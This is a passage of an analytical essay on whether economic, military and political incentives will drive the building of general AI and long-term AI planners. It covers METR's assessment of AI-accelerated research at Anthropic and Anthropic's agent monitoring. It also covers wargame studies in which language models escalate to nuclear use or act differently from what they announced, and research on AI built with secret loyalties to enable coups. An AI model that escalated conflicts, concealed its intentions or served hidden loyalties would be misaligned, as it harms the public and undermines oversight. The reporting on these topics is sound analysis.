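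Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its own work AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the research but did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude graded its own role in them, and a separate copy of Claude checked the grading.

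People at Anthropic approve very few of its agents' individual steps. In August the agents made over a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and around 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

METR has made the most detailed outside assessment of what this achieves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Claude but no payment.

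METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which has grown 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

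METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Much of the evidence for these conclusions is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)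 reports that it includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR about its cause.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in a document in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of that document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

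Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' output. Models improve through bigger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the methods have sped up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total pace, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing stays the same, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of researchers' output, so tripling it requires nine times the output.

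Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, or perhaps ten because each new discovery is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Cotra adds that the company probably couldn't have sped up as much by hiring any number of people, which would make AIs that do research worth far more to it than the salaries they save.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, is more sceptical that faster coding alone can speed up research much, although some colleagues disagree. By Amdahl's law, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the pace of research. A tenfold gain would require AI to speed up nearly everything else, including deciding what to try.

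Choosing research directions is the open-ended part of AI research, and we can learn little about it from METR's public evidence because most of the tasks had clear answers. An AI that did it well would be extremely valuable to a laboratory, which supports the claim that open-ended work pays. But such an AI might not need to plan far ahead, because many ideas for training a model can be tested within days or weeks, and laboratories release new models every few months. The reward for planning the next six months of experiments is large, but the reward for planning the next ten years is much less certain.

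### Three reasons to invest

A company might order $50 billion of chips because its present customers pay enough to justify them, because it expects general AI to bring far larger profits later, or because it fears falling behind its rivals, even if it expects poor returns. The incentive argument relies on the second and third motives, since a good product is enough to explain the first.

Two events would help to tell these motives apart.

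| Main reason for spending | If profit on present sales falls | If all rivals verifiably slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Returns already earned | Spends less | Keeps spending |
| Returns expected from general AI | Keeps spending | Keeps spending |
| Fear of falling behind | Keeps spending | Spends less |

The first event has partly happened. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third while carrying enormous contractual commitments. However, it had made many of them before it knew the result, and a growing company may accept a small loss for ordinary commercial reasons. New orders placed after several bad quarters would be better evidence.

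Anthropic writes that it would expect its published measurements to change if companies coordinated to slow AI development. That might mean its rivals are making it move faster than it would like. But a company that joined a slowdown would have to change its plans anyway, so the remark is weak evidence of this. A better test is whether companies raise their orders just after a competitor announces a new data centre, and cut them when that competitor runs into trouble.

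Knowing how a company uses its chips would also help explain its spending. If most of them serve paying customers, present demand explains much of the spending, but if most train models that won't go on sale for a year, the company is relying on future returns or protecting its position. Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its computing, and several years of such figures from every large developer would be more useful than their executives' speeches.

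Customers have the same motives. Some of McKinsey's respondents plan to spend more on AI even though they haven't seen any profit from it. They may reasonably expect better results from better models, or they may be copying their competitors. Researchers could ask them what they would do if their closest rival stopped using AI.

### Could checkable work pay for general AI?

Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $68 billion. If revenue grew 47% a quarter, it would pass $90 billion a year within three months, but the company also has to pay its staff and other costs.

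If coding brings in 40% of revenue, roughly its share of traffic, it earns about $27 billion a year and would have to more than triple to cover the $90 billion on its own. For comparison, Anthropic's total revenue rose twelvefold in the past year. Customer service, document search and other work with quick feedback would also contribute, so demand for checkable work could plausibly pay for the present expansion, as long as competition doesn't push prices down too far.

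This money could produce general AI even if no customer asked for it. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, and each of 20 industries would pay $1 billion for one that did its routine work. A developer would lose $9 billion on each model it trained for a single industry, but it would make $10 billion if one broad model could serve all 20. The developer would therefore have a reason to build a broad model, which would spread the cost of training across many customers with narrow needs. General AI could then arrive even if premise 1, the claim that planning far ahead brings rewards, were false, though it might not be a long-term planner.

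The weak point is that companies paying for checkable work might end up funding a system that is very good at code and accounts but still poor at judgement, which would not be general AI. METR's finding that models have become better at designing evaluations suggests that judgement can improve too, and faster AI research may help developers find ways to train it. If judgement doesn't improve as a by-product, developers will need customers who pay for it directly. The most likely buyers are the many managers who say AI already helps them make better decisions, and they might want only an adviser.

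## What armed forces and political leaders want from AI

Governments might pay for strategic judgement from AI, even though few companies are buying it. A general can lose a war by landing troops in the wrong place, and a president can lose office by starting the wrong war, so even slightly better strategy could be worth a great deal to them. So far, though, armed forces have used AI mainly for tasks with short planning horizons.

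| Planning horizon | In use | On trial | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Automatic missile defence; drones that steer themselves at the end of an attack | Drones that coordinate with one another | A single American command for uncrewed warfare |
| Hours | Software that ranks targets and matches them with weapons | AI agents that combine intelligence reports | Automatic checks of target lists against public maps |
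| Weeks | Searching and summarising documents | Drafting campaign plans and testing them in simulated wars | AI that chooses the campaign |
| Years | No publicly known AI strategist | Language models that play national leaders in wargames | AI that sets national strategy |

### Weapons that react in seconds

The US Navy's Phalanx gun has protected ships since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without further orders, because a sailor would be too slow. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves towards a target that a pilot has chosen, so jamming the radio link doesn't stop them. Finding targets automatically is harder. A Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that the software finds less than half of targets because soldiers camouflage their equipment.

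The Pentagon wants many more uncrewed weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. Congress must approve a new command, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

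The command's mission is to supply large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons, adapt them quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. If a drone costs $35,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $4 million, an attacker can launch 114 drones for the price of one missile.

Diplomats have focused on these weapons too. Governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. Rules about which weapons may fire without human approval might not cover an AI that advises a defence ministry on where to fight.

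### Targeting within hours

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, mostly works over minutes or hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used it. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed a route and a weapon. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

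The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes in the first 38 days, which implies roughly 325 a day after the first. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

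The former US diplomat Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The war is good evidence that AI can speed up targeting, but it provides little evidence about foresight either way. Maven could help a commander decide which radar to destroy next, but nobody seems to have used it to predict whether destroying 13,000 targets would make Iran give in. We therefore don't know whether a better strategist would have advised against the war or found a way to win it.

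On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame for the Minab school strike. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign said that human analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). They thought the base had probably been on a list that people compiled long before the war. Bloomberg later reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, which found that some analysts had noticed the changes but nobody had entered them in the main database, and that hurried timelines and heavy reliance on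 AI made the error harder to catch (summarised in Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

All of these accounts begin with an out-of-date record, which a longer planning horizon would not have corrected. AI might have corrected it, since an internet search could have revealed the school, as Albergotti points out. More human review was also feasible. If each of 1,000 targets needed 20 minutes of extra checking, 42 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked them all in a day. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that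 protect civilians and so don't get them.

### Campaigns planned over weeks

A military staff planning a campaign compares several "courses of action", such as landing on one island or blockading another, and works out the ships, fuel and ammunition each would need. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave the company Scale AI a contract to build a prototype called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the unit wanted software to summarise information, draft plans, play out each course of action against a simulated enemy and compare the risks. The first users were to be the American headquarters for the Pacific and for Europe.

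Thunderforge is much closer to Drexler's services than to an AI commander. The unit asked for faster planning that would preserve "rigor and human judgment". The greatest benefit may be in collating logistics data, according to The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* (2025). Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Pacific headquarters planned to try the tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise that summer.

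In an advertisement for its e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI promises a 36% cut in planning time, citing results from Thunderforge. The figure comes from the seller and measures the speed of planning, not the quality of the plans. Faster planning can also reduce the need for foresight. A staff that takes 50 days to write a plan has to guess where the enemy will be 50 days later. If it takes 32 days, it can start later, with more recent intelligence, and does not have to predict as far ahead.

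It is easier to tell whether AI produces plans faster than whether it produces better plans. Most plans are never used against a real enemy, and earlier AI planning systems sometimes checked only whether a plan's text seemed plausible, according to *IFPV* (2026). Its system generates plans, tests them in a combat simulation and uses the results to improve them. But a simulation also needs a measure of success. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models' military decisions, warns that systems rewarded for enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat old mistakes about wars of attrition. American commanders in Vietnam reported high enemy body counts for years without getting closer to winning.

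People who know Palantir's plans told Albergotti that the company expects language models to eventually suggest strategies. Albergotti judged in March 2026 that the models couldn't yet do so.

### National strategy and wargames

No government lets AI set its strategy, so researchers have to rely on wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an accident made a move more violent than the model had chosen.

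| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win figures exclude games that a model played against a copy of itself. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

The models' forecasts were fairly good in the games without a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average. With a deadline, some forecasts failed badly. GPT-5.2 had often held back, so its opponents predicted that it would continue to do so. But a losing player had little left to lose near the deadline, and GPT-5.2 attacked. Gemini mentioned that an opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still predicted restraint. These forecasts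 were wrong about the very next turn, and a ten-year strategy would contain many chances to make the same mistake.

The rules of a game can also change how aggressive a model appears. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the result was nuclear war. League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

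Models also give inconsistent advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying which country was asking and how serious the threat seemed. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, so a president who asked the same model the same question twice might get different recommendations.

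*Not Yet* (2026) compared people and models more directly, using Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Human strategies did better because the models relied on a narrow set of standard allocations. All of these studies used models older than the best available in December 2026, and their games cover a single choice or a short crisis. None tested whether an AI could choose alliances, shipyards and research programmes that would leave a country safer in 2040.

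### Would general AI bring a decisive advantage?

A government might want general AI even if it had no use for AI as a military commander. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm every other country. The state would first use AI to speed up AI research, which could turn a lead of months into a huge gap in ability. It could then invent weapons much faster than its rivals. If it learned to track submarines, shoot down missiles or disable an enemy's nuclear command by hacking, the enemy could no longer retaliate.

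The three expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, an outcome they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Katzke and Futerman have a similar worry, but in one of their examples a government goes ahead anyway because it is even more afraid of holding back.

If superintelligence would bring such an advantage, that is evidence that states will want general AI, but only weak evidence for premise 1. The advantage would come from research, engineering and hacking, so a state could gain it with AI that never planned beyond the next experiment, while generals and ministers decided how to use the results.

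Jim Mitre and Joel Predd are more cautious in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation. They take the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" seriously, but point out that how well an institution adopts a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it. France had at least as many tanks as Germany in 1940, but Germany used its tanks better and defeated France in six weeks.

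An opponent can use AI too. Another RAND paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, analyses contests in which AI may help both sides, such as hiding against finding and cyber defence against cyber attack. Edward Geist, a co-author, had already argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could make deception more effective. For example, a navy that fears an enemy will use AI to find its submarines could deploy many decoys.

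The political scientist Stephen Biddle gives tactics more weight than technology. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that since 1918, armies that spread out, hide and combine different kinds of troops have survived firepower that destroys less skilful ones. In July 1944 British forces attacked near Caen with over a thousand tanks and massive air support, but a deep German defence stopped them within days.

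A simple model shows how industry limits the value of skill. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, an army's fighting strength is

strength = *q* × *N*²,

where *N* is the number of units and *q* is the effectiveness of each. If AI makes every unit twice as effective, an enemy can restore the balance with √2 times as many units, or 41% more. A country with larger factories might manage that.

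The same equation also shows what good planning can do. Two equal armies of 100 units would destroy each other. But if one side's planner catches the enemy in two separate halves, its 100 units beat the first 50 and have √(100² − 50²), or about 87, left. They then beat the second 50 and finish with about 71. However, the planner needs to look only days or weeks ahead, and an enemy with a good AI of its own would try not to divide its army.

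Even a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948 or testing a bomb the next year. Supporters of the decisive-advantage argument can reply that superintelligence would improve every weapon at once, and the factories that make them. That is possible, but new factories take time to build, and meanwhile rivals can copy, hide or attack.

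Hegseth named the project to create the new drone command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France later won the war.

### Ruling with fewer people

Political leaders could use AI against opponents at home as well as abroad. A party might ask an AI strategist which districts to contest, which candidates to train and which laws to pass first. But most politicians face an election within a few years, so the rewards of a twenty-year plan may go to a successor from another party. A dictator who expects to rule for decades has more use for such a plan.

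AI can already help with short-term political goals. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a conversation with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. A campaign would value that, but the AI needed to be persuasive for only a few minutes. The campaign's advantage would also shrink once the other party used a similar AI.

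In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a larger reward: if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians, a small group could seize power without their consent. Anyone who seizes power has always needed help from such people, who can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

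Suppose an illegal order must pass through ten people, each of whom has a 20% chance of refusing and stopping it. The order gets through with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient machines replace eight of the ten, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, developers could build secret loyalties into AI, or a few people could get sole access to the best AI for hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy. They recommend that military AI refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control access to the strongest systems.

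A would-be ruler who wants to replace the people a regime depends on has a strong reason to want AI that can do many kinds of work. A regime needs police, accountants, engineers and censors, and replacing them all would take either something close to general AI or many specialised systems, plus robots for the physical work. But obedience would matter more to the ruler than foresight, since an AI police force could follow orders every day without any plan for next year. This is therefore a stronger reason to expect demand for general AI than for AI that plans far ahead.

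### Why leaders might refuse

A leader who hands strategy over to an AI has to tell it what counts as success. That is difficult when "security" might mean more territory, fewer enemies or no war. In League and Dawson's game, the crisis turned nuclear only after the researchers gave one side a definite goal. A human adviser would probably assume that the president wants to win the border dispute without losing the capital, but an AI might need to be told.

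Governments also have to worry about who controls an AI that plans strategy. According to Klare, the United States barred Anthropic from supplying its armed forces after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Other companies could take over work on targeting software, but replacing an AI halfway through a ten-year strategy that nobody else understood would be much harder. An enemy that stole a copy of the AI could also test moves against it until finding one it handled badly.

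Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people, rather than AI, will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises leave a lot of room for AI to influence the options that leaders see, and they don't cover most of national strategy.

Some dictators may find an AI strategist more attractive because, unlike an ambitious general, it can't lead its own coup unless someone has given it a secret loyalty. It could also tell the ruler unwelcome truths that frightened officials hide. But in a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could deepen dictators' delusions, because it would learn from data that censorship and fear had already distorted. Even a very capable AI could cause a famine if it based its plans on false harvest reports.

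Leaders could also give up control of strategy without deciding to. Researchers who study targeting worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without checking it. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality". A targeting officer can compare a recommendation with a photograph, but a minister who receives an AI's twenty-year industrial plan has nothing so simple to check it against, and may either distrust it or approve it because earlier plans seemed to work.

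## Can governments and companies turn down a technology that pays?

Premise 5 of the incentive argument is that nobody can stop companies and governments from building general AI. Critics point to technologies that promised money, military power or longer lives but that people did not pursue. Defenders reply that those technologies were never worth much to anyone who could have built them.

### The case that people can choose

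In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that economic forces are weaker than people assume. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a ban, a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

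Countries with very different cultures have adopted similar rules on human cloning without negotiating them, so Grace thinks restraint doesn't require a world government or a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to assume it does, and to treat even slight pressure to build AI as irresistible. Grace also argues that if building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, they would have no reason to build it, and good information might be enough to stop them. This last argument works only if the builders agree about the danger, and many don't.

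Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveys the historical record more broadly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Maas argues that we underestimate how often governments give up weapons because history books give much more space to weapons that were built than to those that weren't. He has collected about 160 possible cases, but says many need much more study. Some are doubtful. For example, he suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries may be enough to explain it.

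### Four refusals

| Technology | Reward for using it | Who refused | Who broke ranks | How long refusal has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Unclear, and decades away | Nearly every country | Nobody known to have succeeded | About 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Unclear, since nuclear weapons could replace them | The United States in 1969, then most countries | The Soviet Union, among others | Over 50 years in the United States |
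| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year for a large country | Italy and Germany, and in effect the United States | Nobody had to, since each country chose for itself | Almost 40 years in Italy |
| Solar geoengineering | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Every large country | A start-up, on a tiny scale | About 50 years |

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team later cloned monkeys by a similar method. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, although the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it isn't binding and the United States has no federal ban. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sent him to prison, and China didn't use his work to get ahead of other countries.

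Biological weapons are the clearest case of cheating. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. It then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, some of them inside an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this research the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

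The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet case shows how unreliable a promise is without them. But cheating by one country doesn't necessarily force the others to follow. American officials suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk but didn't restart their own programme, probably because they could rely on nuclear weapons instead.

Refusing nuclear power has been expensive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, because regulators kept tightening the rules. If different rules made nuclear power cheaper than coal, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save about $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Closing half of them added about $3.4 billion a year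 in running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The gain from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and 2011, while France gets about 70% of its electricity from it.

A country that refuses nuclear power can still import electricity from a neighbour that uses it, as Italy does from France. A country that refused to build general AI could likewise rent it from abroad, so national refusals wouldn't produce a world without it. Resistance to nuclear power is also weakening. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cites an analysis that links the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* reports that Microsoft has now agreed to buy power from a restarted reactor at the same site.

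The most commonly discussed form of solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Until 2006, even publishing papers on it was taboo among climate scientists. Governments won't use geoengineering without outdoor tests, and opponents block these tests because nobody has shown they are safe. The Dispatch describes a Harvard experiment that would have released several kilograms of material over Sweden in 2021. Opponents included the activist Greta Thunberg and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, and the experiment never took place.

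This restraint may not last either. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico carrying a little sulphur dioxide, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes growing investment in the field.

The temptation to use geoengineering is also smaller than its huge worldwide benefit suggests. A large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, or 1% of the lowest estimate of the total. Similarly, deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer and Moderna would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this gap between the total benefit and the decision-maker's share the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A developer of general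 AI could charge for every use, so it would keep more of the reward.

### Were the refused technologies worth having?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the strongest form of determinism. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the bottom of a valley. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made independently, such as the method of smelting aluminium that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found in 1886.

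Such coincidences show that stopping one inventor usually achieves little. But no government was trying to prevent cheap aluminium, so the coincidences don't show what happens when governments try to stop every inventor. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* also objects that the argument treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed, when it could grow.

Barnett and colleagues argue that most of the refusals aren't real counterexamples. They say nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute, so countries built them. They accept human cloning as "a genuine counterexample", but add that it would take decades to bring any advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that brings "quick, overwhelming" advantages, but can't give it up altogether.

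Nuclear weapons are mixed evidence for this rule. Only nine countries have them, so most of the programmes Maas counts ended without a lasting arsenal. Determinists can answer that West Germany and South Korea had American protection as a substitute. They can also say that one Manhattan Project was enough to create the weapons, however many countries held back afterwards. This second answer matters more for general AI, because the argument is about whether anyone will build it.

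The determinist reply becomes circular if the only evidence that a technology wasn't worth much is that people refused it. *No True Scotland*, a later essay by Maas, criticises a similar habit among people who write about the history of technology. If they count a society as a civilisation only when it built roads and monuments, then every civilisation built roads and monuments by definition. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on clay figures but didn't build carts. Someone can always explain this afterwards by saying that carts were useless without animals to pull them. That may be right, but a theory that allows an explanation like this for every exception can't predict anything.

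A fair test would estimate the reward before looking at the outcome. Researchers could use forecasts from 1980 to list the technologies that experts then thought feasible. Using documents from the time, they would estimate how much one company or government could gain from each, how soon, and whether anything else would serve the same purpose. They would then check which ones people had built by 2020. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* does part of this by looking for cases where someone could expect to capture substantial value but held back because of harm to others.

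However, a collection of refusals can't show how common refusal is. Suppose the researchers found 100 technologies that promised large, quick rewards, and that people had refused three of them. Grace would be right that refusal is possible, but Barnett and colleagues would still be right to bet against it in any particular case.

The determinist rule also supports the claim that general AI is inevitable much better than it supports the same claim about long-term planners. An AI that did most office work could raise a firm's profits within months, which would count as a quick reward. But if governments could resist cloning because its rewards were decades away, they could also resist an AI strategist whose advantage didn't appear until year nine.

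### What is different about AI

In some ways, governments could police general AI more easily than biological weapons. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Training also takes enormous data centres. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, which would use most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site like that is much harder to hide than a germ factory, which the Soviet Union could disguise as a drug factory.

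Software is harder to contain. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who told a Senate hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Nvidia profits when governments leave AI alone, but Dally is right that software is easy to copy, so a general AI would be very hard to withdraw once copies had spread. This is weaker evidence that governments can't prevent the first one, because copying today's software doesn't supply the chips to train a better model.

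Falling costs are a bigger problem for prevention. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. Training costs may fall more slowly, but if a general AI cost $10 billion to train and that fell by two thirds every year, training one would cost about $41 million after five years. Thousands of companies could afford that. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, or governments would have to restrict the chips themselves.

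AI Impacts points out that a data centre's purpose is harder to recognise than a nuclear power plant's. Partial success in restricting AI might also not be enough. A country with two reactors instead of ten has roughly a fifth of the risk, but a single very powerful AI might endanger everyone. Limits on use may not slow development much either, because an AI developer can keep improving a model it never releases, whereas reactor builders learn to cut costs by building reactors.

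Maas adds that abandoned technologies often had a long and uncertain development path, with nothing to sell along the way. AI developers can sell products at almost every step. A nuclear-powered aircraft was useless until it could fly, but a coding assistant that is halfway to general AI already earns billions. AI can also help build its own successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that even if a government could guarantee that one system won't do something dangerous, it would be extremely difficult to guarantee that the system won't help build another that will.

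### A ban on long-term planners

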